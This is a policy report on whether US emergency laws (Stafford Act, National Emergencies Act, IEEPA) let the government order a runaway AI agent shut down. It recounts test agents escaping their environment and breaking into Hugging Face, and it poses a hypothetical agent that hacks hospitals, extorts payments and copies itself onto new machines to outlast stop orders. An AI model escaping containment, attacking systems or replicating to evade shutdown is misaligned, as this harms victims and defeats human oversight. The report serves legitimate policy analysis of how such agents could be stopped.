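# United States emergency statutes and runaway AI systems

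## What it would take to order an AI system stopped

An AI agent is a program, built on a large AI model, that carries out tasks on computers without waiting for a person to direct each step. It writes and runs code, logs in to services and sends messages. Normally the company running an agent can stop it by switching it off. The legal question is whether the United States government could order someone to shut an agent down when nobody who runs it can control it, or when the one company that could stop it won't.

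No federal statute in force expressly authorizes the government to order an AI system stopped. Congress passed most of the existing emergency statutes between 1934 and 1988, with wars, hurricanes, foreign enemies and industrial shortages in mind. Officials facing an AI emergency would have to interpret one of these statutes to cover it.

A stop order is a legally binding government direction to suspend, disconnect or shut down an AI system. Whoever issues one would have to decide whom to address. It could go to the developer, which trained the model; the operator, which runs it for some purpose and is often a different company; the host, which is the cloud or data-center company that owns or leases out the machines; or someone else.

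### What counts as loss of control

A runaway AI system is one doing something harmful that neither its developer nor its operator still controls. Researchers call this "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

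Runaway AI differs from both misuse and ordinary failure. A criminal who points an agent at a hospital controls it, and the police can go after the criminal. When a hospital's scheduling software crashes, the vendor fixes it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, distinguishes these cases from runaway AI by ownership, describing both as having owners whom the authorities can order to act. This distinction is useful but a little too neat, because somebody also owns the machine that a runaway agent runs on. But no person is directing the harm, so the order has to go to a company that may have done nothing wrong and may have no control over what the agent does next.

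RAND's definition of loss of control is one of many. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no consensus. Some writers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than humans, while others apply it to any sufficiently capable AI. They also differ on whether people could regain control. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers outcomes as bad as human extinction. To separate deviation from bounded loss of control, they borrow a threshold of economic damage that the Department of Homeland Security uses to identify national-level events.

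The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly than RAND does, counting only cases where control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts that wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* because it keeps attention on catastrophes.

RAND's broader wording better suits a question about legal powers. If nobody can regain control, a stop order is no help. In a civilizational emergency, as Colgan and colleagues point out, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The law matters most in intermediate cases, where an agent is doing serious damage on machines that can be found, and the companies involved still have lawyers review orders before complying.

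### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The nearest real case so far happened in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had disabled some safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out of the test environment and onto the public internet from July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation group METR later counted roughly 700 attacking agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The two companies contained the attack themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company drove the intruder out of its systems and reported the break-in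 to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI received an alert on July 19, began stopping the test runs, and on July 20 connected its agents to the break-in. By July 23 its staff reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, though they found and shut down one more version on July 29. An official told Reuters on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, in a story CNA published as *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. None of these accounts mentions an emergency declaration, a stop order or any other use of a federal emergency power. OpenAI's description of its initial response names outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected companies, and describes no role for the government.

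This was arguably a loss of control by RAND's definition, but not by the International AI Safety Report's, since OpenAI regained control of its agents within days of noticing them. Nobody had to test the law, because both companies wanted the agents stopped.

### Why the President would need a statute

Suppose OpenAI had refused. The President can direct federal agencies by executive order, but to command a private company he needs a power that comes from an act of Congress or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Constitution alone seldom supplies enough power, so in practice a stop order would usually need a statute behind it.

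President Trump's own orders on AI do not fill the gap. His executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers work with the government on the security of their most capable models. It also forbids reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. The Hugging Face intrusion did not change the approach much. On September 29 the White House presented another executive order together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A President can drop that policy overnight, but legal authority is harder to obtain quickly, because if it does not exist when an emergency begins,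 Congress has to pass it during the emergency.

Congress has put a good many standby powers on the books for such moments. Many of them stay dormant until somebody makes a declaration, a formal act that opens emergency powers. There are three main frameworks for doing so:

- Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President declares a national emergency, a term the act does not define, and thereby activates powers in other statutes, which the President has to name.
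- Under the Stafford Act of 1988, the President declares a major disaster or an emergency, usually at the request of a state's governor, and this opens federal money, staff and supplies to the places affected.
- Under the Public Health Service Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the President, declares a public health emergency, which frees funds and relaxes health-care rules and so might help a hospital under attack without reaching the agent attacking it.

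None of these declarations by itself orders a company to do anything, so readers can infer little from news that the President has "declared an emergency" about whether anyone must switch off an AI system. That depends on which power the government uses, and some powers, including the main ones in the Defense Production Act, require no such declaration.

### A test case in three variants

Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario that is a good test case, partly because it is modest. A developer licenses a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, to customers for private use. A mid-sized firm trains it further to make an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs the agent on leased capacity in a data center. The license governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on. Over several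 weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins to extract payments, which it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. At the bottom, the developer or operator notices that something is wrong. Next, the developer or a cloud provider disconnects the agent from the network and cancels its credentials. The developer can then shut down the model, and after that the data-center company can shut down the facility. The last two rungs are compulsory disconnection by internet carriers and a cut in electrical power, which they consider a weak backstop at best.

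Companies can take the first four steps without a government order, and in July 2026 they did what was needed on their own. Government compulsion matters when a company is unwilling or unable to act, when the agent has compromised the systems the company would use to stop it, or when people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. In the test case, one step is unavailable from the start because the developer has no way to shut the system off.

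Where the agent runs, and who runs it, changes the legal problem a great deal. Hence three variants:

- Variant A: the agent runs on the developer's own servers, and the developer refuses to act. Here, unlike in the Brown version, the developer does have a switch. It cannot steer the agent, but it could turn off the machines. The refusal need not be wicked. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A developer might just as sincerely tell the government that it is overreacting.

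- Variant B: the agent runs at a third-party host in the United States. This is the Brown scenario as its authors wrote it. The host has no quarrel with anyone, and it has a paying customer, a contract and probably other tenants in the same building. It might be glad of an order that gave it legal cover for cutting that customer off. The government would first have to find it, though, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the great training centers.

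- Variant C: copies of the agent run abroad, or a foreign operator runs them. If the machines are in another country, an American order may find nobody there who has to obey it. If the operator is foreign but the machines are in Virginia, the order can reach the machines. There is an oddity here, because a foreign connection makes the agent harder to reach physically and yet can open legal powers that a purely domestic case does not, above all those of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

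Variants B and C may well be the more likely ones in future. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-source model, and its developer cannot recall it. Colgan and colleagues also warn that an agent that can set itself up on new machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order will probably survive the order, whichever statute authorizes it. This warning applies to all three variants.

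### Five questions to put to any emergency power

A power may look impressive on paper and still be useless against this agent. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. What triggers it? The trigger is the set of facts or findings that a statute requires before anyone can use it. The older emergency statutes speak of disasters, war, national defense and foreign threats, and somebody would have to bring a misbehaving program under one of those headings while the facts were still coming in. AI researchers can't offer much help yet. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition people will cry wolf over lesser incidents.

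2. Whom can it bind? A power over telecommunications carriers may not extend to the company that trained the model, and a power over American companies may do nothing about a server in another country. Sometimes there is no name to put on the order. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it wrote that it did not know which model was behind the agents. A stop order issued that day, however sound in law, would have had no addressee.

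3. Can it command a stop, or only supply? Much emergency law exists to get things moving: money, generators, vaccines, steel. Authority to make a company deliver servers ahead of its other orders is not obviously authority to make it turn servers off. This question is easy to overlook, since both kinds of power go by the name of emergency powers and both can sound equally drastic.

4. How fast does it work, and for how long? Agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face over a single weekend. Even OpenAI, which was willing and had its own engineers on the job, needed from July 19 to July 23 to report the model family shut down. A procedure that begins with a governor's letter or a public hearing would start well behind. Duration matters too. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts the incident, from neutralization, which removes the threat, and argues that lifting containment before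 neutralization puts everyone back where they started. An order that lapses after a day or two could do just that.

5. What penalty follows a refusal, and what can a court do? Some emergency statutes threaten fines or prison. Others depend on the recipient wanting federal money, which is no threat at all to a company that wants to keep its model running. The company can also go to court, and there it would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, the rule that courts expect clear words from Congress before they read a statute to grant a power of vast economic or political significance. An order to switch off a leading AI model on the strength of a law from 1934 or 1950 practically invites that argument, and a judge who found it plausible could suspend the order while the agent went on running.

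## The Stafford Act: disaster declarations and what they permit

If an AI agent disabled the computers of several dozen hospitals, a governor's first call to Washington would probably go to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters. FEMA works mainly under the Stafford Act. In 2023 it gave assistance in 84 declared emergencies and major disasters, according to a House committee count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). A President could very likely use the Act in a serious AI incident to get the hospitals real help, but it gives the government almost no power to make a company switch the agent off.

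### What counts as a disaster

42 U.S.C. 5122, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 68—Disaster Relief* (2020), sets separate triggers for the President's two kinds of declaration. A "major disaster" is "any natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane or an earthquake, "or, regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", provided the President finds the damage severe enough. An "emergency" is "any occasion or instance" on which the President determines that federal assistance "is needed to supplement State and local efforts and capabilities" in saving lives, protecting property or public health, or averting a catastrophe. According to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*, fewer kinds of incident qualify as major disasters than as emergencies, but a major disaster declaration brings broader aid.

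Suppose the agent locks the patient records and scheduling systems of hospitals across one state. Ambulances divert, surgeons postpone operations and some patients die. On an ordinary reading this is not a major disaster, because it is neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) points out how odd it is that a bomb killing fifty people could qualify when an equally deadly cyberattack arguably could not. The outage can still be an emergency, because the Act's definition of that term does not list causes.

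Suppose the agent also tampers with the controls of a hospital's boiler, and the boiler explodes. The definition of a major disaster covers explosions "regardless of cause," so nobody has to establish who or what caused this one while the facts are still coming in. But the state must also show that the damage exceeds what it and its local governments can handle. FEMA judges this largely by comparing damage to public infrastructure with the state's population. The Congressional Research Service gives the threshold as $1.42 per resident, a figure that FEMA adjusts for inflation. For a state of ten million people, that comes to about $14 million, and the damage from one wrecked boiler house would fall well short of it.

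The threshold governs only FEMA's recommendation, and the President may approve a request that falls short of it or deny one that meets it. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, New York asked for a major disaster declaration and President Clinton refused.

Both definitions concern harm in the United States, regardless of where its cause is located. Harm can therefore meet them whether the agent runs on the developer's servers, at an American host or abroad.

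### Who has to ask

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) describes federal disaster aid as supplementary help that comes only on request and with approval. In almost all cases, a governor or tribal leader must make the request. A governor must first put the state's emergency plan into effect and report what the state is already spending. For a major disaster, the governor must also agree to share the costs.

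A president can declare an emergency or major disaster on the day it happens, though the process is often slow after a flood because officials have to go out and assess the damage. President Clinton declared an emergency in Oklahoma on the day of the 1995 bombing, and FEMA's search and rescue teams began arriving that afternoon. President George W. Bush declared a major disaster in New York on September 11, 2001. Paperwork would probably not be the main delay in an AI emergency either.

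The President can also declare an emergency without a governor's request under section 501(b) of the Act, when "the primary responsibility for response rests with the United States" because federal authority over the subject is exclusive or preeminent. The President has to consult the governor only if that is practicable. Section 501(b) allows only an emergency declaration, although a major disaster declaration can follow if a governor requests one.

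For a long time presidents used section 501(b) only for emergencies that were clearly a federal responsibility. The Congressional Research Service lists the bombing that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, the attack on the Pentagon, and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which scattered debris over Texas and Louisiana. In March 2020 President Trump declared an emergency for the whole country over COVID-19 without waiting for the governors, the first time a president had done so.

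An agent that broke into federal networks would be an easy case under section 501(b), but an attack on private hospitals or local utilities would be harder. One can argue that the section's exception does not suit incidents in a business setting or in a field that belongs to the states. The Congressional Research Service records that argument about terrorism, along with the contrary view that terrorism is a federal matter wherever it happens. Government lawyers could reply that an agent working in many states at once, perhaps for a foreign operator, is more than any one governor can handle. There is a fair chance they would never have to defend that reply in court, because an emergency declaration mostly provides aid and few people would sue to block it.

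### How the definitions have worked in practice

The major disaster definition is narrow because Congress narrowed it in 1988. Until then, the definitions of both a major disaster and an emergency ended with the words "other catastrophe". President Carter relied on those words to declare emergencies over the chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees by boat in 1980. Some in Congress thought disaster relief was not meant for such events. The 1988 amendments removed "other catastrophe" from the major disaster definition, and the Senate report explained that Congress had not written the law for "the occasionally catastrophic consequences of social, economic, or political activity". A commercial hacking agent that has escaped its operator's control fits that description fairly well. The same amendments widened the emergency definition by replacing its list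 of causes with the President's judgment.

The closest precedent for a computer outage is probably the lead contamination of drinking water in Flint, Michigan. In January 2016 FEMA rejected Governor Snyder's request for a major disaster declaration, saying that the contamination was not a natural disaster and that no fire, flood or explosion had caused it. Snyder appealed, arguing that the corrosive water had in effect "flooded" the city's pipes and that lead contamination is a natural process. The appeal failed, but President Obama declared an emergency. The federal government would probably respond to malicious code in a hospital network the same way, by refusing a major disaster declaration but declaring an emergency.

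The definition of a major disaster proved flexible enough to cover COVID-19, but that flexibility is of little use for AI. Presidents had never before approved a major disaster declaration for an infectious disease, yet every state received one for COVID-19. In March 2020 a member of the House introduced a bill to add public health emergencies to the definition. Legilist (2020), a bill tracker, lists no action on it after its referral to a subcommittee on March 16, and the declarations went ahead without it. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase "any natural catastrophe" as open to kinds of natural event that the list does not mention, but reads the human-caused part as confined to fires, floods and explosions. A virus can pass as a natural catastrophe, but it would be very hard to argue that software is one.

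Terrorist attacks have mostly qualified because most of them are bombings. The Oklahoma City and September 11 attacks both led to major disaster declarations, while the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing led only to an emergency declaration. The mass shootings in San Bernardino in 2015 and Orlando in 2016, where 49 people were killed, are harder to fit, because gunfire is difficult to classify as an explosion. That question did not arise, since California never asked for a declaration and Florida's Governor Scott asked only for an emergency one, with $5 million for protective measures. FEMA refused his request because he had not shown how the response exceeded the capacity of state and local authorities. Scott pointed to earlier events that had qualified, including President Obama's 2009 inauguration and a broken water main in Massachusetts in 2010.

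Almost anything can be an emergency under the Stafford Act's wide definition, but the state must still need federal help. President George H. W. Bush turned down Alaska's request for an emergency declaration after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, although the wide definition was already law. A governor whose hospitals were still operating, with difficulty, on paper records might well be refused too.

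No governor seems to have requested a Stafford Act declaration after a cyberattack, so we can only guess how FEMA would respond. The closest case among the Congressional Research Service's case studies is the "Y2K" problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. FEMA was responsible for preparing emergency services for many simultaneous failures. Without a declaration, it reached out to the states, held exercises and prepared a special supplement to the federal response plan.

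### What a declaration lets the President do

After an emergency declaration, FEMA can pay for protective measures such as shelters and extra police. In Boston, its share was 75 percent of the eligible costs, or just over $6 million. A major disaster declaration can also cover repairs to public buildings and roads, wider aid to households, and projects to reduce future risks.

Private companies get little aid under the Stafford Act. Its definitions cover nonprofit medical facilities, so a charitable hospital could receive aid. But FEMA does not assist businesses, so a for-profit hospital chain would have to seek disaster loans from the Small Business Administration. The Act would have been nearly irrelevant to Hugging Face in July 2026.

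The President's power to give orders under the Stafford Act comes from section 402 for major disasters, section 403 on "essential assistance", and section 502 for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service summarizes these sections as authority for the President to direct any federal agency to use its own authorities and resources in support of state and local efforts. FEMA does this by giving agencies "mission assignments" and generally reimburses them from its Disaster Relief Fund. The orders therefore go to federal officials, and a mission assignment does not expand their powers over anyone else. For example, if the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's civilian cyber defense agency, cannot order a hosting company to disconnect a customer before a declaration, it cannot do so afterward, although it can send more engineers to the hospitals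 and charge FEMA for them.

A determined government lawyer would probably turn to section 403, which allows federal agencies to do work on private land when it is essential to saving lives. Its examples include demolishing unsafe structures and reducing immediate threats to life and property. The lawyer could argue that unplugging a rack of servers reduces such a threat.

The argument has some merit but several weaknesses. Section 403 applies only to major disasters, so without a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion, the lawyer must rely on the vaguer language of section 502. Both sections describe assistance that the federal government may provide, and neither expressly requires an unwilling owner to accept it. A developer that refused to act, as in Variant A, would also invoke the major questions doctrine and argue that Congress would not have hidden a power to shut down AI systems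 in a list that begins with clearing debris.

Other parts of the Act suggest that Congress did consider private companies and mostly chose to rely on their voluntary cooperation. One section, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's text, lets the President make agreements with commercial communications systems to carry disaster warnings if their owners "volunteer the use of their systems". Another section, which comes closer to compulsion, lets the President allocate scarce construction materials at a governor's request for up to 180 days after a major disaster, working as far as possible through the usual suppliers. This power covers supplies like lumber and could not plausibly extend to turning off a computer. An individual who knowingly violates an order issued under the Act faces a civil fine of at most $5,000 per violation, which a company with a frontier model to protect could easily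 afford.

### Title VI and the old civil defense powers

Title VI of the Stafford Act, on "emergency preparedness", comes largely from the Federal Civil Defense Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to prepare the population for a Soviet attack. In 1994 Congress repealed that law and moved much of what remained into the Stafford Act. Title VI uses much broader terms than the rest of the statute. It defines a "hazard" as an emergency or disaster that results from a natural disaster or from an accidental or man-caused event. A runaway agent fits that definition even if it doesn't cause a physical accident such as a boiler explosion.

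Title VI mostly authorizes planning, training, warning systems and grants. Its one coercive power lets FEMA acquire materials and facilities for emergency preparedness by condemnation, which is compulsory purchase with compensation, and take possession immediately. On a bold reading, the government could take over the part of a data center where the agent runs and, as the new host, turn off the machines. No administration appears to have tried anything like this. Congress had shelters and stockpiles in mind, and a court could easily hold that buying machines to switch them off is not "preparedness". FEMA would also need to locate the machines and fund the purchase, and it could not condemn a server in another country. Still, for a single known site in Variant B, this power is the closest the Stafford Act comes to a stop order.

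A separate title of the 1950 law once gave the President wider standby powers to mobilize people, materials and property. They became available when the President or Congress proclaimed a civil defense emergency because an attack on the United States had occurred or was expected. Congress extended the title several times, then let it lapse in 1974. Even if it were still in force, the government would have to call the agent's conduct an attack on the country, which would be hard if nobody had intended it.

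Title VI may matter more through another statute, since the Defense Production Act counts emergency preparedness under Title VI as part of "national defense".

### Help for the victims while others stop the agent

The best case for the Stafford Act rests on a distinction federal planners used at the time of the 2001 anthrax letters. The Justice Department, through the FBI, led "crisis management", which meant finding and stopping the attacker. FEMA led "consequence management", which meant looking after the people and places harmed. An AI emergency would require consequence management whether or not anyone had the legal power to stop the system.

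This work can begin before anyone knows the cause. FEMA's *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), a guide for state and local emergency managers, warns that they may be well into handling the effects before they learn that a cyber incident caused them. It does not expect them to be technical experts, but they need to know which services depend on which systems, whom to call, and how to keep the 911 lines and the water running. This makes the help valuable when an AI agent hides its tracks or nobody has yet identified its developer, because officials can supply a hospital with a generator before they have the name and address that a stop order requires.

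FEMA often works without a Stafford Act declaration, under presidential directives that let it support whichever agency takes the lead, so it is unclear how much of its help requires one. When a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, President Biden refused the state's request for a major disaster declaration, but FEMA still sent a senior official and an incident management team. A declaration chiefly adds access to the Disaster Relief Fund and the Act's aid programs.

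Staffing may be the tighter constraint. The Congressional Research Service cites government auditors who found that FEMA entered the 2025 hurricane season with only 12 percent of its incident management workforce available. In May 2026, a presidential review council recommended changes that would significantly alter FEMA's aid programs.

### Proposals to add cyber incidents

Several people have suggested updating the Act. *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* discusses widening the definition of a major disaster to cover terrorism without fire or explosion, or making emergency declarations more generous. It also reports the worry about "declaration creep", in which increasingly marginal events come to count as disasters. A law journal article, *Networking Emergency Response*, proposes modernizing FEMA and the Act for cyber incidents, starting with a definition of the incident. Such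 amendments would settle the argument about the hospital outage and make it easier for the state to get its money. They would not by themselves give anyone the power to stop the agent, because covering more events does not add to the powers that a declaration provides.

Congress has already created a similar power outside the Stafford Act. The Lobby News' *Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021* (2021) summarizes a bill that lets the Department of Homeland Security declare a significant cyber incident when other resources are likely to be insufficient. Congress enacted a version of it in that year's infrastructure law. The declaration requires neither a governor's request nor a fire or explosion. Once it is made, CISA must coordinate the federal response, and a special fund can pay for response and recovery. But the bill also forbids the declaration to name any affected person or private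 company. This sensibly protects victims who might otherwise keep quiet about a break-in, but it also makes the declaration very different from a stop order.

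## National emergencies and economic sanctions: the National Emergencies Act and IEEPA

A President who wanted to do more than send relief could declare a national emergency. This declaration is separate from one under the Stafford Act. It provides no money or equipment, but it lets the President use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. Presidents most often use it to invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis for most American economic sanctions. Under IEEPA, the President can issue outright prohibitions that can take effect within a day, and people who defy them can go to prison. IEEPA would be the natural basis for a stop order against a runaway AI system, but Congress wrote it for threats from abroad, and the system may be entirely American.

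### What a declaration opens

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four declared national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the bank failures of 1933, and that they kept hundreds of statutory powers in effect. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which set out how to activate and terminate such powers.

Under the National Emergencies Act (*50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*), statutes that confer powers for a national emergency take effect only after the President declares one, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. The President must also name the provisions that he or his officials intend to use. A declaration that named only IEEPA would not make section 706 of the Communications Act, a power over stations and networks, available. A few statutes, mostly about government contracts and property, are exempt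 from this procedure.

Some statutes grant powers during a "national emergency" without expressly requiring anyone to declare one. *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the National Emergencies Act covers every statute that confers powers for use in a national emergency, unless Congress has exempted it. The President must therefore declare an emergency before using the powers in a covered statute. The office, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, had given conflicting answers in 1978 and 1982. One of its reasons in 2016 was that Congress would have had little need to require a declaration if the Act covered only statutes that already required one. The opinion does not deal with provisions that make no mention of a national emergency, such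 as those granting the main powers in the Defense Production Act.

The President largely decides what counts as a national emergency. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, that the National Emergencies Act does not define the term. Presidents have declared emergencies over the hostage-taking in Iran and, in 2025, over trade deficits. An AI agent that had broken into several hundred hospitals and utilities would fit the usual meaning of an emergency better than a trade deficit does.

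A declaration lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and presidents usually do. Chief Justice Roberts remarked in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on tariffs, that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared over the situation at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override the veto.

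The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, the two houses appear to have read this as allowing, but not requiring, a vote under expedited procedures. A committee has 15 days to consider a termination resolution before the full house can take it up. Under the text on GovInfo, the government's document site, ending an emergency does not cancel penalties incurred while it lasted. These rules suit a stop order fairly well, because the order can stay in place as long as the President keeps renewing the emergency.

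### How IEEPA works

Presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act by 2021, and IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of them, according to a Brennan Center count that Bullock and colleagues cite. To use IEEPA, the government must meet two easily confused requirements, one about where the threat comes from and one about who has an interest in the property.

Under section 1701 of the U.S. Code, the President may use IEEPA's powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States. The President may use the powers only against the threat named in the declaration and must make a new declaration to use them against a new threat.

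Section 1702 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, contains the property requirement. It lets the President "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property, and dealings in it, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in that property. The order can bind any person, and cover any property, subject to American jurisdiction. Running an agent on a server is plainly a use of the server, and the power to "prohibit" that use clearly includes stopping it. The Stafford Act contains no comparable power.

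The Treasury Department can put a foreign person on a sanctions list without a prior hearing, and every American company must then freeze that person's property and stop doing business with them. Since 2001 the President has also been able to block property during an investigation, which would help in the first days of an AI incident, when officials might suspect a foreign operator without being able to prove it.

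Two lesser-known parts of section 1702 would also be useful. The first lets the President require any person to hand over records and give information under oath about foreign interests in property. Officials could use it to ask hosting companies who is renting the machines. The second gives anyone who complies in good faith with an IEEPA order a full defense against being sued for it. The host in Variant B would want this protection.

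Outright confiscation is much harder. The President can take title to foreign property only while the country is fighting an armed conflict or after foreigners or a foreign government have attacked it, and only from someone who planned, authorized, aided or took part in the fighting or the attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government money held in American accounts. A runaway agent may have no such attacker behind it, but the government doesn't need to own a server to have it switched off.

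The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using IEEPA powers and must report to it immediately afterward. The report must explain why the President believes the threat comes from abroad, which will be the weakest part of the administration's case if the AI agent is American.

Violators face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the Treasury adjusts the dollar figure for inflation. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A rich company might treat the civil penalty as a cost of doing business, but the threat of prison would probably do more to deter its executives.

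### A foreign operator on American machines

IEEPA works best in the half of Variant C where a foreign operator rents machines in Virginia. Because the operator is abroad, the government can plausibly argue that the threat comes from there. The lease, the account and the modified model are property in which a foreigner has an interest. The President could require the host to stop serving this customer.

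A suitable emergency may already exist. On April 1, 2015, President Obama issued Executive Order 13694, which declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activities originating abroad or directed by persons abroad and allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of those behind them. The emergency was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump amended the order so that its sanctions apply only to foreign persons. Until then, they could in principle apply to Americans too. Like any national emergency, it lapses unless the president renews it each year.

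The wording of the 2015 order fits human hackers better than a runaway agent. If the agent runs in Virginia and its operator has lost control, the operator's lawyers could argue that the activity neither originates abroad nor is directed from abroad. A sanctions power that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2024, *Confronting asymmetric and malicious cyber activities*, has a similar problem. It covers foreign persons who are responsible for or complicit in significant cyber activities from abroad, or who knowingly engage in them. An operator who lost control of an agent did not knowingly engage in its attack on a hospital. Perhaps "responsible for" is broad enough to cover carelessness, but a President who needed to act quickly would do better to declare a new emergency that described the agent accurately, which would require drafting and signing only one document.

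Software that nobody controls may not be property that IEEPA lets the President block. In 2022 the Treasury imposed IEEPA sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that hides where cryptocurrency came from, because North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. Some of its users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court held that the central programs were not property under IEEPA because the developers had given up any ability to change, remove or control them, so nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

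When a runaway agent runs on leased servers, the model and the machines both have owners, and either can be the subject of an order. If the agent has copied itself onto hijacked computers across the country, its foreign operator has no interest in those computers, which belong to the victims, and has lost practical control over the copies. *Van Loon* would then help anyone resisting a blocking order, though other appeals courts need not follow it. It would be odd for the President to lose his power over an AI system because nobody else could control it, but the statute depends on property, which usually has an owner.

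In the other half of Variant C, the machines are abroad. IEEPA orders bind people and property under American jurisdiction, so they cannot compel a data center in another country. The President can still put pressure on the foreign host by forbidding American companies to sell it chips, software or network services. The President can also block bank transfers in which a foreigner has an interest, which might matter in the test case because the agent collects payments from its victims. Such pressure has sometimes changed the behavior of governments and banks over months, but an agent that needs only electricity and a network connection could keep running for quite a while.

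### An American host that does not know its customer

In Variant B, the government can proceed as in Virginia if the agent is running on a foreign customer's account, but IEEPA probably gives it no authority to act if the customer is an American firm. The host may not know whether the customer is foreign, because customers can sign up through a reseller or under a false name.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies, modeled on the checks that banks make. According to Bullock and colleagues, the rule would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records about them and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a powerful AI model suitable for malicious cyber activity. The legal basis was IEEPA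 and the 2015 cyber emergency, together with a 2021 order by President Trump and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110.

The identification duty would have been more useful for a stop order than the reporting duty. The reports concerned training, so an already trained agent might never have triggered one. A verified name on the account could have saved officials days of searching.

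The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. On his first day back, January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the department to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order on identifying cloud customers remained in force, so the department still had a basis for that part of the proposal, but no final rule appears to have followed. Officials in an AI emergency would have to rely on whatever the host happened to know and on IEEPA's power to demand records.

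### A home-grown system

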